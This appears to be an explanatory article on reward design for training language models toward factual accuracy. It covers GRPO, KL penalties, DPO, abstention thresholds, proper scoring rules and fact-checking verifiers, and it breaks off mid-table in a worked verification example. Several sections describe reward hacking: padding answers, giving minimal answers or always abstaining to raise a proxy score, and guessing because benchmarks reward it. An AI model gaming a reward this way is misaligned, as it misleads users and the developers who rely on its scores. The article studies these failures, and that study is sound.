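# Reward design and computing cost in reinforcement learning for factual accuracy

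## How reinforcement learning trains a model to be accurate

Reinforcement learning trains a program by scoring its attempts at a task and adjusting the program so that high-scoring attempts become more common. Developers use it to teach language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to follow instructions, solve math problems and write working code. Researchers have also tried to use it to make models state fewer falsehoods.

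A language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, before reinforcement learning, when it learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous body of text. Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025), in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*, point out that this objective puts statistical probability ahead of factual correctness. A sentence with a wrong date can be about as probable as one with the right date. Reinforcement learning can instead act on the whole answer. If a procedure can score answers for truth, training can raise that score, which is called the reward. Most of the difficulty lies in finding a reward that tracks the truth.

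### Hallucination, abstention and factual precision

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* defines hallucinations as plausible but false statements that language models generate. In a paper of the same name, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large openly available model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

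*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of hallucination. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the user's prompt or a supplied document, while an extrinsic hallucination has no support in the model's training data. The birthday error is extrinsic, as are most of the errors that factuality training targets. Here, a hallucination is any false or unsupported statement presented as fact, so "I don't know" is an abstention rather than a hallucination.

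Graders count errors differently in short and long answers. A short-form answer states a single checkable fact, and graders usually mark it correct, incorrect or not attempted. A long-form answer, such as a biography, makes many claims, some true and some false. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, measure such answers with two quantities. If an answer contains T claims and the evidence supports S of them, its factual precision is S/T and its detail level is S. A biography with 20 claims, 15 of them supported, has a precision of 0.75 and a detail level of 15. A biography consisting of one supported claim is almost useless, but it has a perfect precision of 1 and a detail level of 1.

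Chen and colleagues use "hallucination rate" in two ways. For long answers, it is the share of claims that are wrong, which is one minus precision. For short answers, it is the share of questions answered wrongly, which a model can lower by abstaining more often without learning anything new.

### One training step

For example, a training step on the question "In what year did Marie Curie win her second Nobel Prize?" (the answer is 1911) goes as follows.

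1. The training program sends the question, the prompt, to the current model. In this setting researchers call the model the policy, because it is a rule that assigns a probability to every possible next token given the text so far.
2. The policy writes several answers. It picks each token at random according to those probabilities, so the answers differ. Each one is a rollout.
3. A scoring program gives each rollout a reward.
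4. An optimiser adjusts the model's internal weights so that tokens from high-reward rollouts become more probable and tokens from low-reward rollouts less probable.

The next step starts with other questions and fresh rollouts from the adjusted model.

The fourth stage needs a rule for how hard to push each rollout. Raw reward is a poor guide, since a 0 may be the best answer of the batch or the worst. An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second network to predict the expected reward and pushes each answer according to how far it beats the prediction. That second network is typically about as large as the policy. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which drops the second network and compares each rollout with the others for the same prompt:

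advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose the policy writes four answers to the Curie question, and the scoring program gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer.

| Rollout | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| "1911" | 1 | 1 | 1.41 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "I'm not certain of the year" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
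| "1903" (her first prize) | −1 | −1 | −1.41 |

The four rewards, 1, 0, 0 and −1, have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of about 0.71. Dividing each reward's deviation from the mean by the standard deviation gives advantages of about 1.41 for "1911", −1.41 for "1903" and 0 for the two abstentions. The update therefore makes "1911" more likely and "1903" less likely, and has no direct effect on the abstentions. (Dividing by three instead of four when averaging the squared deviations gives a standard deviation of about 0.82 and advantages of about 1.22 and −1.22, but the update has the same direction.)

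An abstention's advantage depends on the rewards of the other rollouts for the same prompt. If the rewards had been 0, 0, 0 and −1, the mean would be −0.25 and each abstention would get an advantage of about 0.58, so abstaining would become more common. With three correct answers and one abstention, the abstention would get an advantage of −1.73, so abstaining would become less common. If all four rollouts earn the same reward, the prompt gives no training signal, which is one reason to draw many rollouts. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that GRPO often runs with far more samples per prompt than other methods, and that the most informative prompts can be the hard ones where only a few samples succeed. DeepSeekMath used 64 samples per question.

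Dividing by the standard deviation can exaggerate small differences when the reward is a fraction such as factual precision. If four answers have precisions of 0.70, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.72, the last gets an advantage of 1.73, the same as a lone correct answer among three abstentions, although the gap of 0.02 may be only scoring noise. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) uses a variant that subtracts the mean but does not divide, which gives the last answer an advantage of only 0.015. Amatya and colleagues named the paper's method FactGRPO.

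In basic GRPO, every token in a rollout gets the same advantage. If a long biography gets a low score because of one invented date, the update makes its correct sentences less likely along with the date. *FARCA* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tries to fix this by making the fact-check and the update cover the same unit of text, and by giving less weight to fact-checks that seem unreliable.

GRPO also limits the size of each update. For every token, it multiplies the advantage by the ratio of the new probability to the old one, but it caps the gain once the ratio leaves a narrow band. With a band of 0.8 to 1.2, raising a token in "1911" to 1.5 times its old probability gives no more gain than raising it to 1.2 times. The model then needs new rollouts and new rewards before it can move further in the same direction.

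### The KL penalty

The cap limits single steps, but many small steps can still carry a model a long way from where it started. Most methods therefore include a penalty for drift. In the form that Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give, training looks for the policy that maximises

average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference)

Here the reference is usually the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. KL, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how differently the two models spread probability over possible answers. It is zero when they agree exactly and grows as they differ more. The coefficient β sets how strongly training penalizes this difference. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. A learned reward is accurate only for answers like those it was learned from, and without the penalty a model can collapse onto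 a single high-scoring answer. Srivastava and Aggarwal describe the extreme case, in which a model drifts into gibberish that happens to exploit a flaw in the reward.

The objective has an exact solution, which multiplies each answer's probability under the reference model by exp(reward/β) and rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose the reference model answers the Curie question correctly 20% of the time, abstains 30% of the time and answers wrongly 50% of the time, with rewards of 1, 0 and −1 as before. At β = 5 the best policy differs only slightly from the reference model, with 26% correct, 31% abstaining and 43% wrong. At β = 0.5 it has 80% correct, 16% abstaining and 4% wrong.

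Now suppose the model hardly knows a fact, and before training it answers correctly 0.01% of the time, abstains 30% of the time and is otherwise wrong. At β = 0.5, the optimum is 0.2% right, 76% abstaining and 24% wrong. The model gives far fewer wrong answers but has learned almost nothing about the question. Even 0.2% is optimistic in practice, because 64 rollouts would include the right answer less than 1% of the time, and an answer that is never sampled earns no reward.

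So reinforcement learning of this kind mostly redistributes probability among answers the model can already give. Consistent with this, *DeepSeekMath* reports that training on mathematics raised the accuracy of the majority vote among several sampled answers, but not the chance that at least one of them was right. That result covers one model on two sets of problems, and the paper suggests that its choice of training questions and simple sampling may have contributed. Still, the arithmetic gives good reason to expect the same with facts, which often can't be worked out from anything else, as with a person's birthday.

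Developers set β, the weight of the penalty, by judgement. DeepSeekMath used 0.04, while Chen and colleagues, in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, used 0.001 for one model and 0.003 for a smaller one. Others omit the penalty, as *AgentMath* (2025) does so that the model explores more widely. For factual accuracy, the only risk I see in omitting it is that no penalty then limits how far a flawed reward can shift the model.

 

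### Online and offline training

GRPO is an online method: it scores fresh answers from the current policy, so the scoring program has to run throughout training and keep pace with it. Direct Preference Optimization, or DPO, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, is offline in its standard form. Developers sample answers once, usually from the starting model, sort them into pairs of a better and a worse answer, and then train on that fixed set. For each pair the procedure minimises

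−log σ( β log[π(better)/π_ref(better)] − β log[π(worse)/π_ref(worse)] )

where π is the probability under the model in training, π_ref the probability under the reference model, and σ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the better answer gains probability relative to the reference and the worse one loses it. Rafailov and colleagues derive this formula from the KL-penalised objective above, so the pull towards the starting model is already inside it.

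For factual accuracy, a fact-checking program scores the answers used to form the pairs. In FactGRPO, Chen and colleagues sampled ten answers to each of about 4,000 prompts, measured the factual precision of each answer, and kept the pair with the widest gap in precision. They required a gap of more than 0.1 and lengths within about 10% of each other. Answers that omit false claims tend to be shorter, so without the length condition the model learns from DPO to write short answers.

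A fixed set of pairs becomes outdated during training, because it shows the starting model's mistakes and the model may later make different ones. *DeepSeekMath* compared online and offline versions of a simpler technique, which trains only on correct answers, and found that they performed similarly early in training but that the online version was clearly better later. It is disputed whether that advantage carries over from mathematics to facts, since Amatya and colleagues found that the choice between online and offline training mattered little. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that DPO also has online variants, which generate new pairs as training proceeds.

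### Where the reward comes from

All of these algorithms take the reward as given. Developers have four main ways of producing one.

The oldest kind of reward for chatbots is based on human preference. People see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, and developers train a reward model, a network that outputs one number per answer, to predict their choices. Under the usual formula, an answer that scores one point higher should win about 73% of comparisons. This method suits qualities such as helpfulness or tone, for which nobody can write a rule. It rewards accuracy only to the extent that the people comparing the answers check the facts. In the FactGRPO paper, Chen and colleagues cite an estimate that verifying a single long response by hand costs about four dollars. A language model can replace the human as an LLM judge, but they consider that inadequate for facts because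 even the best models hallucinate while judging.

When a question has a known answer, the scoring program can compare the rollout with it. Multiple-choice questions need only an exact match. Grading free text usually requires a language model, which can accept "in 1911" as well as "1911". Developers can also set a separate reward for abstaining, as *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) does. These methods don't help with a biography, because two excellent biographies of the same person may have almost no sentences in common.

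Code and formal proofs allow a stricter test. A computer can run the code on sample inputs, or check the proof with a proof assistant such as Isabelle, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows. Researchers call rewards based on these checks, or on matching a known numerical answer, verifiable rewards.

For long factual answers, the usual approach is to check claims against documents. A verifier, typically a language model with a search engine, extracts the claims and looks for evidence on each, and it can make errors at every stage. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen and colleagues compare the whole answer with retrieved documents, without extracting claims. Their Binary Retrieval-Augmented Reward (Binary RAR) is 1 if the comparison finds no contradiction and 0 otherwise.

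### Why facts are harder to check than code

A model might be given the prompts "Write a function that sorts a list" and "Who is Leon Wildes?" A computer can check the function using only the function and some lists. The test takes a fraction of a second, gives the same result every time, and passes only code that sorted those lists. Weak tests can let bad code through, but developers can add more tests.

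The second prompt comes from the FactGRPO paper. In an early experiment, the model replied that Wildes is an immigration attorney, added that details of his work were not readily available, and then gave many correct facts about immigration law. The answer had high factual precision and a high detail level but contained almost nothing about Wildes. An answer can thus make only true, supported claims and still not address the question, a problem with no real counterpart in the sorting case.

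Checking facts is also difficult because the evidence lies outside the prompt, in documents that may be missing, out of date or wrong, and a language model has to judge whether a passage supports a claim. There is also no list of what a complete answer should contain. *From Refuse to Richness* (2026) observes that claim-checking methods score only the claims a model makes, not what a rich answer should include. The model therefore loses no reward for an omission unless developers add a term for it, such as a bonus for detail, and that term creates its own loopholes.

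Exact checks cover the final result but not the reasoning that led to it. Judgements of the reasoning can also be unreliable: *DeepSeekMath* reports that about 20% of the labels in a well-known set of step-by-step mathematical judgements, made by trained annotators, are wrong. Training on exactly checkable tasks also does not necessarily make a model accurate on other tasks. In the FactGRPO paper, Chen and colleagues compared two reasoning models, which had undergone heavy reinforcement learning on such tasks, with non-reasoning models from the same developers. Average factual precision on six sets of long-form questions was 44.7% for DeepSeek-R1 against 55.0% for DeepSeek-V3, and 38.3% for QwQ-32B against 51.4% for Qwen 2.5 32B. They suspect that training aimed at mathematics and code neglected factuality. The comparison cannot establish this because the paired models may differ in other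 ways, but it is evidence against the idea that better reasoning automatically makes a model more accurate.

### What kinds of evidence exist

Whether a reward for factual accuracy works is partly a mathematical question, because one can prove which behaviour earns the most points under a given scoring rule. Kalai and colleagues do this for tests that give no points for "I don't know", and *Nature* published a version of their argument as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). Such a proof applies to any model that maximises the score, though real training may stop well short of the maximum.

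Researchers measure how often a verifier is wrong by comparing its verdicts with those of careful humans. The resulting error rate describes a fixed set of answers, but training tends to push the policy toward answers that the verifier misjudges. Observing this effect requires controlled experiments, in which a team trains the same starting model with different rewards and compares the results. These experiments provide the most direct evidence on reward design, but the team that proposes a reward usually also picks the model, the test questions and the judge.

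Amatya and colleagues independently rebuilt five published methods and could not fully reproduce any of them. On a common set of tests, none of the methods significantly outperformed the model it started from, except in two long-form cases. Some of the runs were much smaller than the originals (the FactGRPO run used a tenth of the published training steps), so a failure to reproduce does not always refute the original result.

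Computing records list the hardware and hours a training run used. Studies of the people who design rewards can show how much skill and trial and error went into a published formula, which readers cannot learn from the formula alone. Only observations of deployed models provide evidence of what users encounter, but this evidence is the hardest to trace to a reward because developers change the training data, the model's size and its access to search at the same time.

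## Theory: when the highest score is not the most accurate answer

For a short answer, the points attached to each outcome decide when a guess earns more than "I don't know". Suppose a scoring program gives c points for a correct answer, w for a wrong one and a for an abstention, and the model's best answer has probability p of being right. Answering earns pc + (1 − p)w on average, while abstaining always earns a. Answering therefore earns more only if

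p > (a − w) / (c − w)

The threshold depends only on the relative position of a between w and c, so adding a point to all three rewards or doubling them leaves it unchanged.

### Five rewards and their thresholds

The simplest reward gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Its threshold is 0, so any guess that might be right scores higher on average than abstaining. A random date offered as a stranger's birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang et al., 2026) compares a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else with a three-valued reward that gives abstentions 0. *KnowRL* (Ren, Qiao et al., 2025) gives 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for an explicit refusal and −1 for an error. An answer with probability p of being correct therefore earns 3p − 1 on average, which is more than the 1 point for refusing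 only when p is above 2/3. Binary RAR gives an abstention the same 1 point as a correct answer, because "I don't know" contradicts nothing.

| Reward | Correct | Abstain | Wrong | Answering pays if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct-or-nothing | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| TruthRL, two-valued version | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| TruthRL, three-valued version | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1/2 |
| KnowRL, correctness term | 2 | 1 | −1 | 2/3 |
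| Binary RAR | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 (so never) |

KnowRL's actual threshold can differ from 2/3 because the full reward has two more terms. The first adds a point if the output follows the required format and subtracts a point otherwise. It doesn't affect the threshold if answers and refusals follow the format equally often. The second is the share of factual claims in the model's reasoning that a knowledge base supports, between 0 and 1. If that share averages f for attempted answers and g for refusals, the threshold becomes (2 + g − f)/3. Reasoning that contains no factual claims gets a share of 0. If refusals come from such reasoning and attempts average 0.6, answering has the higher expected reward when p is above about 0.47. If refusals average 0.9 and attempts 0.3, p must be above about 0.87.

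Under Binary RAR, abstaining never scores lower than answering, however much the model knows. Chen and colleagues, who designed Binary RAR, rely on the KL penalty to preserve the starting model's correct answers. The model in the earlier example answers the Curie question correctly 20% of the time, abstains 30% of the time and is otherwise wrong. In the exact solution of the penalised objective, Binary RAR multiplies the probabilities of correct answers and abstentions by the same factor, so their ratio stays at 2 to 3. With a very small β, the wrong answers vanish, and the model answers correctly 40% of the time and abstains 60% of the time. With the same β, the three-valued reward would shift almost all the probability to the correct answer. Binary RAR's optimum thus depends heavily on how often the starting model abstained.

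Without the penalty, a model gets the same reward for any mixture of correct answers and abstentions, even if it abstains on everything. Real training could drift toward that outcome because the same weights handle all questions. On hard questions, abstentions score higher than wrong answers and become more common. On easy questions, a group of correct answers and abstentions all score 1, so training does not make the abstentions less common again. As a second safeguard, Chen and colleagues would stop training if any test of general ability fell by more than 10%, and they report that their models mostly kept their accuracy.

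### What GRPO does to the threshold

GRPO computes each rollout's advantage relative to its group, so two rollouts in a group that earn the same reward always get the same advantage. TruthRL's two-valued reward gives −1 to both an abstention and a falsehood, so the update cannot favour the abstention over the falsehood, whatever the other rollouts are. Wei and colleagues give the smallest case, a group of one abstention and one falsehood, where both advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

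Adding a correct rollout to the group still doesn't favor abstentions over falsehoods. With rewards of 1, −1, −1 and −1, the correct answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and the other three get −0.58 each, whether they are falsehoods or admissions of ignorance. Abstention can only lose probability in such a group, so it should disappear over many steps. Wei and colleagues observed it falling quickly to nearly zero. If one of the three is an abstention that scores 0, the advantages become 1.51 for the correct answer, 0.30 for the abstention and −0.90 for each falsehood.

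Dividing by the standard deviation can override the designer's threshold for attempting an answer. Suppose seven of eight rollouts abstain and one attempts an answer. The attempt gets an advantage of 2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, however large or small the gap in points, so its expected advantage is positive when p is above 1/2. This holds for KnowRL's correctness term too, despite its nominal threshold of 2/3. In a large group where nearly all rollouts attempt an answer, the threshold returns to about 2/3. A variant of GRPO that skips the division, like the one in FactGRPO, keeps the threshold that the points imply.

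### Why tests that reward guessing may keep hallucinations alive

Kalai and colleagues place the guessing incentive in a longer argument, which starts with pretraining. They show that a model trained on an error-free corpus would still produce errors, by linking the writing of true statements to the easier task of recognising them. Any language model can serve as a classifier: count a statement as valid if the model assigns it a probability above a cutoff. If the model rarely generates errors, this classifier must be good. Where no classifier could be good, the model must therefore generate errors. In symbols,

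error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, and δ measures miscalibration as the difference between the total probability the model places on statements above the cutoff and the total probability the training text places on them. For birthdays, |V|/|E| is tiny because each person has 364 wrong dates. Kalai and colleagues argue that ordinary pretraining also keeps δ small, since a model with a large δ could reduce its training loss by simply rescaling its probabilities.

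For facts with no pattern behind them, such as birthdays, the bound depends on what share appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% do, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Kalai and Vempala had already proved a version of this, without prompts or the option of saying "I don't know", in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023).

The bound does not make hallucination inevitable. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program with a table of known answers and a calculator never hallucinates if it answers "I don't know" to everything else. The bound allows this because the program is badly calibrated as a model of text. Later training could move a language model in that direction, so the bound does not explain why errors persist. Kalai and colleagues attribute their persistence to the tests that developers use to compare models.

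Kalai and colleagues prove that under any grading that gives 1 or 0, with 0 for abstentions, the best response is never an abstention, whatever the model believes about the answer, because some answer must have a positive chance of earning the point. If two models have the same knowledge, but one admits uncertainty and the other always guesses, the one that guesses gets the higher test score. Of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined, nine grade this way. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade on a ten-point scale, and under its instructions "I don't know" may still score below a fair answer with some hallucination. They conclude that adding a few hallucination tests cannot offset the incentive to guess on all the others.

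The algebra in this argument is sound, but the causal claim is weaker. It requires that developers shape their models to do well on these benchmarks, and that this pressure is strong enough to explain the errors. The preprint supports this with the benchmark survey and an analogy to students who bluff in exams, but it reports no experiment that trains one model under two grading schemes. When the reward itself is a correct-or-nothing grader, however, the incentive acts on the model directly, so the argument does not need these assumptions.

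### Confidence targets and the replies to them

Kalai and colleagues propose that benchmarks state a confidence target t in the prompt. The instructions would tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, because a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, a correct one earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. Putting these values into the threshold formula gives exactly t. The penalty is 1 point at t = 0.5, 3 points at 0.75 and 9 points at 0.9. (The preprint prints 2 for the middle case, which does not fit its own formula.)

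The proposal is to state the target in the question, for two reasons. First, if graders penalise errors by an unstated amount, no single model can be best, because a cautious model scores higher when penalties are heavy and a bold one when they are light. With a stated target, one model can in principle be best at every target. Second, developers have to agree on a scoring rule, and they may accept an arbitrary number more easily if the instructions disclose it. The proposal also covers mainstream benchmarks, including SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can repair real software.

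*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that wrong answers are not always random guesses, since models also repeat common human misconceptions. A model that is 90% confident in a popular myth will state it at any confidence target below 0.9, so better incentives can't remove that error. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) extends the argument about incentives from benchmarks to learned reward models. If a reward model favours long, confident answers, training moves the policy toward detailed fabrications, even without a benchmark.

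Other papers test whether models follow a stated scoring rule. *I-CALM* (2026) leaves the model unchanged and puts the payoffs in the prompt. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested twelve versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using an equivalent rule that gives 1 for a correct answer, t for an abstention and 0 for an error. At t = 0.75, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the rate by 0.8 percentage points, even though a higher t rewards abstaining more.

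A model that applies the rule to fixed beliefs can never decline a question at one target and answer it at a higher one. Without the added line, individual models broke this condition on up to 40% of questions. Moon also told the models how likely a candidate answer was to be correct and asked whether to give it. On a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the target, the models averaged 0.037. Lack of self-knowledge can't explain that result, because the prompt supplied the probability.

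These were small models, and larger ones do somewhat better. Moon reports that the four frontier models in Kalai and colleagues' own case study abstained more as t rose, although at targets of 0.75 and 0.9 all of them scored lower than a model that always abstains. It also matters whether a model is only told the rule or is trained on it. Moon cites 2025 work by Mohamadi and colleagues in which one model trained to read the penalty from the prompt responded to it only weakly, while models trained separately for each penalty did well at high penalties. This suggests that models learn a fixed threshold built into the reward more easily than one that changes with the instructions.

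### Scoring stated confidence

A reward could also score the model's stated confidence q that its answer is right. A scoring rule is proper if stating the true probability p earns the highest score on average. Many natural rules are not proper. For example, if a correct answer earns q points and a wrong one loses q, the average score is q(2p − 1), so a model that is 60% sure does best by claiming 100%.

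The Brier score is proper, meaning that a model gets the highest average score by reporting its actual confidence. If the model reports confidence q, it scores −(1 − q)² for a correct answer and −q² for a wrong one. If its actual confidence is p, its average score is −p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q². The slope of this average in q is 2(p − q), so the average is highest at q = p. A model that is 60% sure averages −0.24 if it reports 60%, −0.33 if it reports 90% and −0.40 if it reports 100%.

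Moon notes that proper scoring rules are mixtures of the scores for single answering thresholds. For example, suppose the model states confidence q, and the grader then draws a target t uniformly at random between 0 and 1. The grader counts the answer if q exceeds t, and otherwise gives the model t points, as for an abstention. Averaged over all targets, a correct answer earns 1 − (1 − q)²/2 and a wrong one earns 1/2 − q²/2. Each reward is half the Brier score subtracted from a constant that depends only on whether the answer was correct.

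That constant matters in training because the policy chooses the answer as well as the confidence. Under the plain Brier score, an honest model averages −p(1 − p), which is as high at p = 0 as at p = 1. The model could earn a perfect score by giving an absurd answer and stating 0% confidence. With the extra constant, the average is (1 + p²)/2, which rises with p, so better answers earn more. A proper rule encourages honest confidence, but the reward needs another term to encourage useful answers.

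Stated probabilities also fit poorly into ordinary conversation. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a model that says it is 1/365 certain of a birthday. They prefer "behavioural calibration", where a model gives the most useful response that it is at least t confident in, and testers compare its accuracy and error rates across several values of t.

### Precision rewards for long answers

Factual precision, S/T, where S is the number of supported claims and T is the total number of claims, is an obvious reward for long answers, but it is undefined for an answer that makes no claims. Amatya and colleagues explain that FactGRPO uses S/(T + 1) to avoid dividing by zero. Binary RAR comes close to requiring that every claim be true. The table compares S/T and S/(T + 1) with an all-or-nothing reward, assuming a verifier that makes no mistakes.

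| Answer | S/T | S/(T + 1) | All-or-nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" (no claims) | undefined | 0 | 1 |
| 1 claim, supported | 1 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 20 claims, all supported | 1 | 0.95 | 1 |
| 20 claims, 19 supported | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 20 claims, 15 supported | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0 |

Under S/T, an extra claim with probability p of being true raises the expected reward if p exceeds the precision of the answer so far. An answer with 15 of 20 claims supported therefore gains from a claim that is 80% likely to be true. A perfect answer gains from no uncertain claim, so a cautious model should state one sure fact and stop. The rule also rewards padding, because adding trivial truths raises the score of any flawed answer.

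Under S/(T + 1), adding a claim raises the expected reward if p exceeds the current score, which is always lower than the precision. After one claim that is certain to be true, this threshold is 0.5, and after twenty it is 0.95. Suppose that every claim the model could add is 95% likely to be true. Its expected precision is 0.95 at any length, but its expected reward is 0.48 with one claim, 0.90 with 20 and 0.94 with 100. Adding 1 to the denominator therefore creates a mild bonus for length. Amatya and colleagues make the same point about FactGRPO's released settings, which give zero weight to a separate term for detail.

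With that separate term, λ log(1 + S), a claim can be much less likely to be true and still raise the expected reward. For an answer with 20 of 20 claims supported, a weight of λ = 0.1 reduces the required probability from 0.95 to 0.86. A weight of 1 reduces it to 0.47, so adding a claim that is slightly more likely to be false than true can raise the expected reward. A designer who sets the weight to get more detail is therefore also choosing how many errors to accept, even if the formula has no explicit term for errors.

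All-or-nothing scoring removes this trade. Each extra claim multiplies the chance of a perfect answer by p, so adding an uncertain claim always lowers the expected reward. An answer with twenty independent claims, each 95% likely to be true, has an expected reward of about 0.36, compared with 0.95 for an answer with one such claim. An answer with one error also gets the same reward as an answer with fifteen. If each of the twenty claims is 80% likely to be true, only about 1% of answers pass, and a group of eight rollouts contains no passing answer about 91% of the time. Such groups give no training signal, and the answers that do pass will mostly be short. As with abstention, only the KL penalty and early stopping keep the answers detailed.

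Chen and colleagues defend the binary reward by arguing that it is harder to exploit than a fractional score, which gives partial credit for stylistic changes that happen to mislead the verifier. The arithmetic above assumes that the verifier is always right, so it cannot settle that point.

### When a proxy can be gamed

All of these rewards are proxies, measurable stand-ins for what users want from an answer. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) explains that proxies are hard to avoid because text generation has fully known rules but no built-in reward, so developers have to construct one from data.

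*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) formally defines a hackable proxy reward. A proxy is hackable with respect to a true reward if switching from one policy to another can increase the expected proxy reward while decreasing the expected true reward.

Factual precision meets the definition. Suppose a user values each supported claim at 1 point and each unsupported one at −2. Policy A writes biographies with 20 claims, 19 of them supported, so each biography is worth 17 points. Policy B writes one supported claim, worth 1 point. Precision ranks B first. S/(T + 1), where S is the number of supported claims and T is the total, correctly ranks A first, but padding can raise it. Five relevant true claims score 0.83, and adding fifteen true but irrelevant ones raises the score to 0.95 while making the answer worse.

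Skalse and colleagues proved that almost every proxy has this problem. If training may choose any policy, including policies that randomise, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant. When the model gives a single answer, a policy is a set of probabilities over answers, and its expected reward is the average of the answers' rewards, weighted by those probabilities. Two rewards can then rank all policies the same way only if one is a rescaled copy of the other.

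The theorem shows that, among all possible policies, some change raises the proxy reward while worsening the true goal. It does not show that training will make that change from a given starting point. Software tests are hackable in the same sense and have still been useful rewards. The practical question is how far training can go before raising the proxy no longer improves the true goal.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) examined what happens when a policy is optimised against an imperfect reward model. A large reward model stood in for human judges, and smaller proxy models were trained on its comparisons. As the policy was optimised against a proxy, the proxy's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose at first and then fell. Larger proxies and more comparison data delayed or reduced the decline. The study measured agreement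 with another model rather than truth, so it provides little evidence about factual accuracy in particular, but it showed that optimising a reward can improve the intended outcome early in training and worsen it later.

In their survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) report that many learned reward models for mathematical and other reasoning lose accuracy when the subject, difficulty or format of the input changes. Reinforcement learning causes such changes because it alters the answers that the reward model has to judge. Models that score each reasoning step give more detailed feedback, but their noisier scores can lead to severe reward hacking, and scoring only the final result sometimes works better. Liu and colleagues also warn that a reward model's accuracy on a fixed test may not predict how useful it is in training.

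### What the arithmetic assumes

The threshold formula assumes the model can act on p for each question, but a model can only treat questions differently if its internal state distinguishes them. Suppose a model can give the correct birth year for 40% of minor scientists, but its internal state doesn't distinguish those 40% from the rest. Under the +1/0/−1 reward, its best policy is to abstain on every question, including the ones it would have answered correctly. Two models with equal knowledge can therefore give very different numbers of correct answers under the same reward.

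The formulas also assume a correct grader. If a grader accepts a share e of wrong answers and rejects a share d of right ones, the threshold for the +1/0/−1 reward becomes (1 − 2e)/(2 − 2d − 2e). With e = 0.2 and d = 0, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining once p exceeds 0.375, so a lenient grader encourages guessing. With e = 0 and d = 0.2, the threshold rises to 0.625. Under pass-or-fail rewards, false rejections are a bigger problem for long answers because each claim adds a chance of failure. If a verifier wrongly rejects each true claim with an independent probability of 2%, a fully correct answer with twenty claims fails about a third of the time.

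Treating claims as independent is a simplification. A model that confuses two people with the same name will get most of a biography wrong at once. If twenty claims are each 95% likely to be right, and are either all right or all wrong, the whole answer is right 95% of the time, rather than the 36% that independence implies. Real answers lie somewhere between these figures, and all-or-nothing scoring penalizes length more when errors are closer to independent.

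Finally, the theory assumes that training reaches the optimum, which can include behaviour that the starting model almost never samples. Chen and colleagues found that one of their starting models rarely abstained even when the prompt invited it to. In such a case, the theory gives the direction in which the reward pushes the model, but not how many steps the change takes, whether it carries over to questions outside the training set, or how it affects the model's other skills.

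## Measurement studies: how well machines check facts

The precision formulas take as given how many claims an answer makes and how many of them the evidence supports. Developers mostly get these counts from verifiers that other researchers wrote to test finished models. FactGRPO's reward uses one called VeriScore, and three of the other methods that Amatya and colleagues rebuilt rely on its predecessors, FActScore and SAFE.

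### Checking one short biography

Suppose a model answers the prompt "Tell me a bio of Marie Curie" with this text:

> Marie Curie was born in Warsaw, the capital of Poland, in 1867. She shared the 1903 Nobel Prize in Physics and won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1910. She and Pierre spent their honeymoon cycling. Her life is a lighthouse for young scientists.

A check in the style of VeriScore takes four steps.

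1. A language model goes through the text sentence by sentence and rewrites it as short claims that make sense on their own, so "she" becomes "Marie Curie".
2. The program sends each claim to a search engine as a query and keeps the titles and short excerpts, or snippets, of up to ten results.
3. A language model reads each claim next to its snippets and labels it supported or unsupported.
4. The program divides the number of supported claims by the number of claims.

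Suppose that none of the snippets happens to mention the honeymoon.

| Claim | True? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Marie Curie was born in Warsaw | Yes | Supported |
| Marie Curie was born in 1867 | Yes | Supported |
| Warsaw is the capital of Poland | Yes, but not about Curie | Supported |
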